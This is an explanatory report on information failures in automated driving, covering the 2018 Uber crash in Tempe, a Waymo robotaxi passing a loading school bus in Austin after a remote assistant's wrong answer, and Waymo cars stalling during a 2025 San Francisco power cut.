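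Uber's emergency rules then applied. The software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over. During this delay, it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the hazard remained after the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

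The one-second delay has an obvious flaw, but removing it would probably not have saved Herzberg. Braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests the car would still have hit her at 50 km/h or more. The system had already lost more time in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the delay and raised the limit on how fast braking builds up to 20 m/s³. In the company's own simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

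### What the operator could see

The car was on the second loop of a fixed test route. A tablet on the dashboard displayed the route and the car's movement, and the operator could use it to record unusual events. She told investigators that she had been using it moments before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. Her phone records showed that a television programme had streamed throughout the trip. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash.

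About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the driver took the wheel three seconds later. Looking at a phone had therefore not kept her from responding to an alarm, at least at that point, but the alarm for Herzberg sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

A driver watching the road could have seen Herzberg without any alarm. Four days after the crash, police repeated the scene under the same lighting, with an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle. A colleague driving the same Volvo could see the officer from 194 metres away, but was travelling at only 8 km/h and presumably knew to expect somebody, so the distance is a poor guide to normal driving. The NTSB estimated more cautiously that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash. It accepted that even such a driver might not have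 noticed Herzberg while the car was still in the bend before the crash site.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its brakes would have engaged 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, tested a standard Volvo with a motorised dummy on a closed course, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

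### What Uber knew about its operators

Uber had a camera pointed at every operator and a rule against using phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The company therefore knew that some operators were looking at phones, but it could not tell how common this was, because it kept a record of a video check only when the check found a violation. Without the total number of checks, it could not calculate how often they found one.

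Managers told investigators that they checked videos of operators infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a possible violation. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the operator to take notes on the system's behaviour. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, partly so that it could run more cars. The NTSB criticised the change because it left one person watching the road instead of two. The change probably also reduced the number of video checks, since nobody else was in the car to report an operator for using a phone. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of this operator before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

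### Where information failed to arrive

The table lists the main information-transfer failures. Assigning each one to a form involves some judgement.

| Link | What happened | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors to path prediction | The software ignored Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her | Received but not taken in |
| Path prediction to braking | The software predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact | Wrong, then late |
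| Driving software to operator | The operator had no sign that the classification kept changing; an alert came at 0.2 seconds | Absent, then late |
| Volvo's collision warning to operator | The warning was off while Uber's system drove | Absent |
| Road to operator | Herzberg was in view, but the operator was looking down | Not taken in |
| Operator to driving software | The software had no measure of whether the operator was watching | Absent |
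| Operator to Uber | Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely watched the videos | Received but not taken in |
| Uber to Arizona | The state required no application or safety plan for tests with an operator aboard | Absent |

The missing link from the operator to the software is arguably the worst of these, because Uber's emergency plan depended on that link. The software withheld braking partly to give the operator time to act, but it had no information about whether the operator was watching the road. Even the invented car in the earlier examples had to detect a hand on the wheel before it gave up control.

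Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians. The people who ran the training therefore expected something that the software was not designed to handle. Either the software's designers were never told about these encounters, which would be a failure of information transfer within the company, or they knew and put the work off, which would be a poor decision. The NTSB report does not establish which happened, so it is unclear whether this problem belongs in the table.

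Herzberg may also have been acting on incomplete information. Signs on the central reservation directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, but a brick pattern there looked like a path. The NTSB could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down. It thought methamphetamine in her blood might have affected her perception and judgement.

### Why supervisors lose track

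Attention fades during long periods of watching for something that rarely happens, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It could help explain how an operator who had driven the same loop dozens of times came to find it dull. But a decline during this trip does not fit the evidence well. The operator put the phone in the console before the drive began, and her longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came on the first loop.

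Over-reliance fits better. According to research that the NTSB cites, people are worse at noticing automation failures when those failures are rare. Improving the software can therefore make its human backup less effective while the software still needs one. Uber's record may have encouraged over-reliance. Of the 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode before Tempe, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car. An operator who heard about them could reasonably have concluded that other drivers were the danger.

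People can also be confused about which mode is active, as in the invented case of the lost status message. Nothing suggests that this happened in Tempe. The operator had switched the system back on 19 minutes earlier, and the investigators judged that the operator understood how it worked. Switching on Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, so the mode determined both who was steering and which protections remained.

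Finally, a person who looks up needs time to rebuild all three levels of situation awareness. The operator in Tempe had about one second after she looked up, and she used nearly all of it before she began to steer. Remote staff face a version of this problem when a car signals for help.

The official levels of automation do not fully describe her job. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) sets out the industry's scale, which runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road continuously. At level 4, the car needs no supervision in suitable settings. Uber was building a level 4 system, but during testing its operators had to watch the road as a level 2 driver does.

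### Experiments on silent failures

In a silent failure, an automated car does not recognise or avoid a hazard and gives the driver no request to take over. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, list the Tempe crash among real-world examples and summarise earlier experiments. In one, by Louw and others, lane-keeping failed without warning, and drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed from their lane more often. In another, by Bianchi Piccinini and others, drivers braked later in silent failures than when driving manually.

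The system in Tempe failed to warn the safety driver for two different reasons. For 4.4 seconds the software predicted no collision, so even a very sensitive collision alarm would not have sounded. It then identified the emergency but gave no alert for the next second, and an earlier alarm could have fixed only this second problem.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a display could help with the first. They put 48 experienced drivers in a moving simulator of a level 2 car, with information projected onto the view of the road. One group saw coloured boxes around objects the car had detected. Another saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove in daylight and half at night.

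Each driver faced six silent failures, three with hazards in plain view and three with hazards that were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, or the green line ran straight through the hazard. An observant driver could spot the mismatch and take over.

Drivers took over in about 85 per cent of cases, with an average margin of 1.1 seconds. The odds of a successful takeover were over 90 per cent lower at night. The type of display had no statistically significant effect on success, but the study had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so this is weak evidence that displays do not help. A further analysis suggested that they helped indirectly, by improving drivers' awareness.

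The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness by 0.61 points compared with no display, where the overall average was 5.2. The planned path did not significantly improve awareness, but it increased trust by about 16 points on a scale where answers ranged from 0 to 91. Drivers who saw both the boxes and the path trusted the car about 21 points more than those who saw neither, but did not report significantly better awareness. This is worrying because the car in the experiment was repeatedly about to hit something.

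Unlike the operator in Tempe, these drivers had also practised on a silent failure beforehand and then encountered six more in a single drive. They had good reason to stay alert, yet they still missed about one in seven. The software in Tempe had the data for a similar display, which could have shown Herzberg's label changing from vehicle to bicycle. But such a display is projected onto the road, so the operator would have had to be looking there to benefit from it.

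### Is "lost situation awareness" an explanation?

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak supervision. It called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

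Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, had used the term "complacency" as an example of what they considered a bad explanation. They argued that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking a problem into things that researchers can measure, that no evidence could show it to be false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to pay less attention to states of mind, which they can only infer, and more to what people do.

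Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, made the same complaint about situation awareness. An investigator says that someone lost situation awareness because they were complacent, and knows they were complacent because they lost situation awareness. For Dekker, the loss is only the difference between what the person knew then and what the investigator knows now. HindSight (2016), an air traffic safety magazine, made the milder point that "loss of situation awareness" is like saying someone died of a heart attack, which is informative but leaves many questions open.

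In their 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed to a large body of experiments on situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from how well someone performs. They also rejected the charge that these ideas are unfalsifiable. Endsley argued in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that critics of the three-level model had misunderstood it.

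Dekker and Hollnagel would probably say that "complacency" adds nothing to the fact that the Tempe operator was watching a television programme. The word might even mislead, because it covers both a deliberate choice to watch something else and a gradual lapse by someone trying to pay attention. They would find it more useful to know that the operator glanced away 23 times in three minutes, or that the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Such details point to specific repairs, whereas "complacency" suggests telling operators to try harder.

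Parasuraman and colleagues could reply that the camera recorded the operator's inattention for the whole trip, so nobody had to infer it from the crash. The footage includes the 26.5-second look away on the same stretch of road 23.5 minutes earlier, when nothing happened. Because this evidence of inattention does not depend on the outcome, Dekker's charge of circularity does not apply. The theory of complacency also makes a falsifiable prediction, that operators look away more when the software fails less often. Uber had the footage and driving logs to test this.

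On this crash, Parasuraman and colleagues have the better argument about circularity. But Dekker and Hollnagel are right that the label explains little by itself, including why the software gave no earlier alert or why managers did not watch the videos. A weaker form of the circularity problem also affects the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which drivers rated their awareness after each event. A driver who had just failed to avoid a pedestrian may have given a low rating for that reason, which would make awareness look like a better predictor of success than it was.

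Dekker worries most about what happens to people who are said to have lost situation awareness. He describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had lost it and was therefore negligent in causing two deaths. US law bars lawyers from using NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, which limits the harm an official finding can do, but this does not stop a prosecutor from using the concept.

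When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and added a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The camera supplies some of the feedback missing in Tempe, and it relies on what people do, as Dekker and Hollnagel recommended. But it tracks only where people look, so it cannot detect whether someone facing the road has understood what is on it.

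## A wrong answer from a remote assistant: Austin, 2026

Unlike the car in Tempe, whose operator looked away from the road, a driverless taxi has nobody behind the wheel. When its software cannot interpret a situation, it can send a question to a remote employee. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent such a question. The employee gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while pupils were boarding.

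There was no crash. The case is useful because investigators published both the question and the answer, which show how a person's mistake undid a correct decision by the software.

### How remote assistance works

Much of the public information about remote assistance comes from letters that seven companies wrote to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that the driving system in Aurora's driverless lorries alone decides whether and how it can safely act on an assistant's advice.

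A Waymo car's driving system sends a request to a remote assistant when it encounters something ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed without help. McNamara, the company's head of operations, told Markey that assistants do not monitor the vehicles for trouble. Waymo (2024) gives the example of roadworks where the cones are in an unusual pattern and the software must determine which lane is closed. The request goes to an available assistant whom Waymo has certified for that type of question.

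Companies differ in what they let remote assistants see. Motional, another of the seven, lets its staff use the cameras and sensors outside the vehicle but none inside the cabin. Zoox's staff can also see what the driving system has detected and the actions it has planned.

Waymo's assistants handle requests ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. They also help after accidents. When a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, an assistant rang the emergency services and later directed the stopped car to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl reported minor injuries.

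The software keeps control of the car while it waits for an answer. McNamara says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before one arrives. The software can use or reject any answer it does receive. The assistant then returns to a pool to wait for a question from another car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. All seven companies refused to say how often their assistants step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

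In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes through a network connection. Tesla allows this as a last resort, from a standstill and at no more than 16 km/h. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Its staff have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at about 3 km/h, but they have used it only in training.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks Waymo makes this distinction too sharply. He argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. The Austin case gives his view some support, since the car moved off after the assistant's answer even though the assistant never touched the controls.

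### The morning of 12 January

At about 7:55 that morning, the bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street, which has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. It stopped in the right-hand lane, flashed its red lights and extended its two stop arms, the hinged signs that swing out from the side of the bus. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped.

The Waymo car, with nobody aboard, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three westbound cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another eastbound car passed in the lane to its right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car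 drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

Six vehicles passed the bus, and five of them were ordinary cars, presumably driven by people. Education Week (2026) reports that some other security videos also show human drivers passing buses alongside Waymo cars.

### The recall and the incidents after it

Waymo had issued a recall a month earlier because its cars were passing school buses, but it had traced those incidents to a different cause. It explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes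 classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on.

In those cases the software itself produced the false information, and Waymo's explanation does not mention remote assistants. The company updated all 3,067 affected driving systems between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

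Waymo robotaxis continued to pass stopped school buses illegally after the update. The Austin school district said that five incidents took place in November after an update (Shepardson, 2026), and its count had reached 19 by early December (Michigan Public, 2025). In one of these, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was still crossing the street. By January the count was about two dozen (Claims Journal, 2026). The NTSB is also looking at a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. It later added an incident from 25 March (Talk1370, 2026).

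In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). The lack of citations is better evidence for Austin than for other cities. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses carry cameras that record violations automatically, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car.

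Waymo and Koopman also disagree about how the cars compare with people. When Waymo announced the recall, it said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman roughly estimates that they had been perhaps ten times worse. A fair comparison requires the number of stopped buses each kind of driver met, not just the number each passed. The five ordinary cars on East Oltorf Street show that people break this law too, but one bus stop is not enough to establish a rate.

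The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March 2026. Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began that January, so in 2027 or early 2028. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them.

### Why did the assistant answer "No"?

The NTSB has established the wording of the question, the answer, the assistant's location and what the car did next. Its preliminary report does not describe what was on the assistant's screen, how long the assistant looked at it or how the answer affected the software's decision. Any explanation of the mistake is therefore an inference, though some fit the facts better than others.

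Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence. The assistant worked in Michigan, and the office says the Waymo assistants without American licences are in the Philippines. The question put to the assistant was also about what was visible, not what the law required. The office also asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant an outdated picture. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres. That is far too short to matter here, because the car had already stopped for the bus and other cars had time to pass, but the picture could still have frozen.

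A poor view is a more plausible explanation. The three cars that overtook the bus drove between it and the Waymo car and may have briefly hidden the stop arms. The lights were flashing, so a still picture could have been taken while they were off. The Waymo car was also facing east soon after sunrise on a clear January morning, so the sun may have dazzled its cameras.

The wording may also have contributed. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and a "No" could mean either that the assistant saw no school bus or that the assistant saw one without active signals. Someone in a hurry might have taken "signals" to mean the turn signals. Or the assistant may have seen other drivers going past and assumed that the bus was not loading.

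Shepardson's article states that those other drivers prompted the Waymo car to send its question, which is another inference. The NTSB reports only that the car sent it "once stopped", and does not say that the passing cars were the reason.

The car moved off after the "No", so the answer very probably released it, but this is not quite certain. Waymo's software resolves most of its questions without human help, and its cars had passed buses before for reasons unrelated to remote assistance. Only Waymo's logs can show whether this car would have left anyway.

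The car's software received wrong information from the assistant. The transfer of information to the assistant could have failed in any of the four ways: the picture may have been missing the stop arms, out of date or misleading, or the assistant may have misread a clear picture. The remedy depends on which of these happened.

### How a wrong answer replaces a correct belief

If the assistant had never answered, the car could have stayed where it was until the bus retracted its arms. A late answer would also have been harmless. Of the four forms of failure, only wrong information was likely to make this car do something dangerous, because it removed the uncertainty that was keeping the car stopped.

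Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90 per cent, and assistants get one answer in 100 wrong, whichever answer is the right one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the signals are active after a "No" are

(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.09,

which is a probability of about 8 per cent. One answer from a fairly reliable person has turned near-certainty into an unlikely possibility. A cautious program would still wait, since a one-in-twelve chance of driving past a loading school bus is far too high. A program that treated the answer as a fact would set the chance to zero and go.

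All seven companies assured Markey that their software ignores dangerous advice, and his office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is more believable when the software can check the advice against its own sensors. McNamara describes a Waymo car that delayed following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross it. But when a car asks for help because it cannot tell whether a bus has its signals on, it has little to check the answer against. The way past the bus in Austin may also have looked clear, so software that checked only for collisions would have had no reason to reject the advice.

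### An STPA of remote driving

Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2021), in *Systems-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles*, applied STPA to remote driving. Their operator sits at a steering wheel and pedals and sees the road through camera images that arrive over a mobile network. They consider two losses, harm to people and damage to property, and four hazards:

- The vehicle does not keep a safe distance from nearby objects.
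- It leaves its intended lane.
- It breaks the law, for example at a red light or stop sign.
- It exceeds the speed or forces that are safe for its surroundings.

Passing a school bus falls under the third hazard. Hoffmann and Diermeyer don't mention information in any of the four hazards. They follow Leveson and Thomas's rule and leave lost or wrong messages for the search for causes.

They found 17 unsafe control actions for the brake alone. In one, the operator stops braking too soon where a sign or signal applies, which is close to what the Waymo car did in Austin. They listed 27 causes of another, in which the operator does not brake for an object ahead. Of these causes, 24 concern the operator's mental model or the feedback that shapes it. For example, the object may be outside the camera's view, image compression may blur it, or the network may deliver information in the wrong order.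 The other three concern poor training or lack of practice.

Many of these causes could also mislead an assistant who only answers questions. But the list omits badly worded questions, because remote drivers are not sent questions. An STPA of remote assistance would have to treat the question as part of the car's feedback and check whether the assistant can tell from it what information the software lacks.

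### Delay, awareness and workload

Most of the experiments on delay that Hoffmann and Diermeyer cite involve people controlling a machine directly. Adams found in 1961 that people became worse at following a path as the transmission delay grew. Later studies found that a varying delay is worse for driving than a constant one, and that a predictive display helps. Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 56 km/h, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street, a car travels nearly five metres in that time.

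Companies reported average one-way delays of up to 300 milliseconds to Markey's office, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. The office found no research or federal standard that defines how much delay is dangerous for remote assistance. For a stationary car, a fraction of a second matters much less than the several seconds a person needs to look and reply. A correct answer can become outdated in those seconds. If a bus driver extends the stop arms just after an assistant has correctly answered "No", the car has to detect the change itself.

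The assistant also has to gain situation awareness from nothing. The operator in Tempe had travelled along the road before looking up, whereas an assistant may have been dealing with a different car in a different city a moment earlier. Hoffmann and Diermeyer cite several studies of whether headsets, other displays or better video improve a remote driver's awareness. Better pictures mainly help with perception, Endsley's first level. An assistant could also answer the Austin question with little more than perception, without thinking about why the bus had stopped or whether a child might cross.

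Companies manage their remote assistants' workload differently. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo measures its assistants' performance by correctness and handling time, which can conflict when a picture is unclear and a longer look would help. A surge of requests, like the one during a 2025 power cut in San Francisco, makes it harder to manage workload and to balance correctness against speed.

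### Ways to catch a wrong answer

Waymo could require evidence with each answer, for example by having the assistant mark the stop arm on the picture and choose "folded", "extended" or "cannot tell". A short video would be safer than a still picture because it would show the lights through a full flash. These checks would catch careless answers and cases where the arm or lights are hidden, but not an assistant who looks carefully and still misreads the picture. Each answer would also take a few seconds longer, so Waymo would need more staff to handle the same number of requests.

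A second assistant could check the first, which would double the staff time for such questions. With the invented numbers above, two "No" answers would reduce the chance that the signals are active from about 8 per cent to roughly one in 1,100, if the two people make mistakes independently. But if a passing car hides the stop arm in the only picture available, both may give the same wrong answer. Showing the second person a later picture or one from another camera would help more.

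Alternatively, Waymo could let a "Yes" keep the car stopped but not let a "No" release it. The car would wait until its own sensors detected that the arms had folded or the bus had left. If the answer did release the car on 12 January, this rule would have prevented the violation. However, if the software misread a parked bus, the car could be held up indefinitely, and impatient drivers behind it might pull out to get past. Waymo could limit this by passing the question to its senior team after a minute or two. For school buses this seems the best of the three remedies, since a wrong "No" could kill a child and a bus seldom stays at a stop for long.

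Retraining is a weaker remedy. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires further training before the assistant returns to work. That makes sense if the assistant was careless, but if the wording or the picture caused the mistake, the next assistant may repeat it. May Mobility turns each session that its staff could have handled better into a training simulation, which at least gives others a chance to learn from it.

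Waymo could also have kept its cars away from school buses until it had fixed the problem. The Austin school district asked it to stop operating while pupils were travelling, and Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused the district's request. Koopman suggests the less drastic options of putting safety drivers in the cars or using the online apps that track school buses to avoid them. Safety drivers would be expensive, and the Tempe crash shows that they can fail too. Avoiding the buses would mean longer routes and some lost business on school days, but it would reduce the risk whether the fault lay with the software, the question or the assistant.

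## Robotaxis stopped by a power cut: San Francisco, 2025

On 20 December 2025, three weeks before the Austin incident, a power cut put out traffic lights in nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions and requested help from remote assistants. So many requests came in at once that the assistants fell behind, and cars waiting for answers blocked buses, fire engines and an ambulance. In Austin, a late answer would have done no harm, because the car could safely stay where it was.

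### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune. Some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and one resident found five crowding the junction outside his flat. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and the city's trains and trams ran a reduced service.

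Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that the car may cross, and the car waits for the reply.

Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the state's paid robotaxi services, give most of the known times. Waymo (2026) filed its account on 30 January. The city replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also written on behalf of its fire, police and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026), reprinted from the San Francisco Chronicle, fills some of the gaps with the mayor's text messages to Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive.

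| Time | Waymo | City |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | First dark signals; cars cross them without notable trouble | |
| 2:20 pm | A car blocks traffic at the burning substation | Firefighters take time to move it |
| About 3 pm | Starts recalling cars because its own depots have lost power | Dispatchers start ringing Waymo's hotline for emergency services |
| 4 pm | Tells the Chronicle that service continues | |
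| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal and answers slow down | |
| 5:14 pm | | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 to 5:53 pm | A car blocks Grant Avenue near a fire | Sends two "avoid the area" messages, then waits on hold |
| 5:46 pm | | The mayor texts Mawakana about the blocked fire engine |
| 5:55 pm | Suspends rides | |
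| 6 to 8 pm | | Receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time |
| 8:24 pm | Mawakana tells the mayor that all locations are clear | |

Suspending rides did not clear the streets at once, because each empty car still had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out to reach its depot, or find somewhere to park.

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the commission's definition, a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops the car later drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to fetch it. Several later accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), for example, refers to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", nearly twice the number Waymo counted.

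Waymo cautions that the figure includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as a car yielding to another stationary vehicle. This is a fair objection, but the company has not published a count that excludes them.

### Effects on emergency services and public transport

The SFMTA found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency services were mentioned in about a fifth of them, and a quarter involved more than one car. In seven, Waymo cars blocked vehicles run by Muni, the city's public transport service, and delayed one of them by 41 minutes.

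The true number was probably higher. Most reports came from members of the public who rang the city, and emergency crews and transport controllers had more urgent work than filing reports. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city's records show at least four. Neither side estimated how much the stopped cars slowed traffic overall. The SFMTA admits that their effect is hard to separate from that of the power cut.

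Dispatchers received about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day, the large majority of them unrelated to driverless cars. They also rang Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. State law has since limited the wait to 30 seconds.

At a public hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge that had delayed its answers to the cars, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports. The city was supposed to use the hotline to deal with cars that had not received an answer, but both channels failed together.

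Waymo also kept the mayor poorly informed. His first texts about blocked streets received a thumbs-up emoji. In the 8:24 pm message, Mawakana wrote that Waymo's teams had cleared the locations before seven and had said they would tell the mayor. "Sorry about that disconnect," she added. The mayor then had to ask whether the cars were completely off the roads.

### Was it the power cut or the management?

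Three days after the power cut, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributed the city-wide gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. Waymo's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers. Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

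The 7,000 crossings, an average of eight or nine for each of the 829 cars, show that the software could usually handle a dark signal. However, a car that crosses eight junctions properly and blocks the ninth for half an hour can still delay a fire engine, despite its good success rate. Judging the effect on traffic would require data on how long the stops lasted, which Waymo has not released.

Koopman, the safety engineer who also commented on the school-bus incidents, told Fortune that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and in his view it should have suspended service as soon as they started having trouble. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

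The two explanations overlap more than their tone suggests, because Waymo's backlog is the shortage of capacity that Koopman describes. They differ on whether the company should have foreseen the shortage and how soon it should have acted.

Koopman has the better case on the first point. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that this was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. Waymo's remark about smaller outages confirms that it knew the situation. Waymo also had an earlier warning about the hotline. According to the SFMTA, during another emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted.

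It is less clear whether Waymo suspended rides soon enough. If its account is right, its cars were coping until about 5 pm, and the company suspended rides 55 minutes later. Suspending them at noon would have removed transport on a day when trains and trams were running badly, perhaps unnecessarily. But a car was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 pm, and Waymo was recalling cars from 3 pm because of its own depots. By then it had reason at least to reduce the number of cars on the road, since a recall works much better while the cars can still get home.

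Koopman separates software from management a little too sharply, because Waymo programmed its cars to wait at a junction, when in doubt, until a person replied. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who defended Waymo, told the Chronicle that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been allowed to proceed without this check, which amounts to a criticism of the software's design. The design was sound for one car with a free assistant, but not once the company had hundreds of cars relying on the same few people.

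Experts on self-driving cars told Axios they suspected that a loss of mobile service had also contributed by interrupting the cars' contact with remote assistants. Waymo's January filing does not mention this, although it answers a direct question about causes. The possibility matters because adding assistants does not help a car that cannot reach them. Nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, so a complete loss of contact seems unlikely, but slow or patchy connections would be consistent with this.

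### A queue with invented numbers

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a service with plenty of spare staff can collapse within minutes. A fleet of 800 cars shares 10 assistants, who spend 30 seconds on each request. Each assistant can answer 120 requests an hour, so all ten can answer 1,200. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every two hours. The fleet sends 400 requests an hour, a third of what the assistants can handle, and hardly any car has to wait.

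The margin looks even better from minute to minute. About seven requests arrive in an average minute, and the ten assistants could answer 20. If the cars run into trouble independently, the number of requests per minute follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of about 2.6, the square root of the average. A minute with more than 20 requests would be over five standard deviations above the average. A manager with a month of such data might well conclude that ten assistants were too many.

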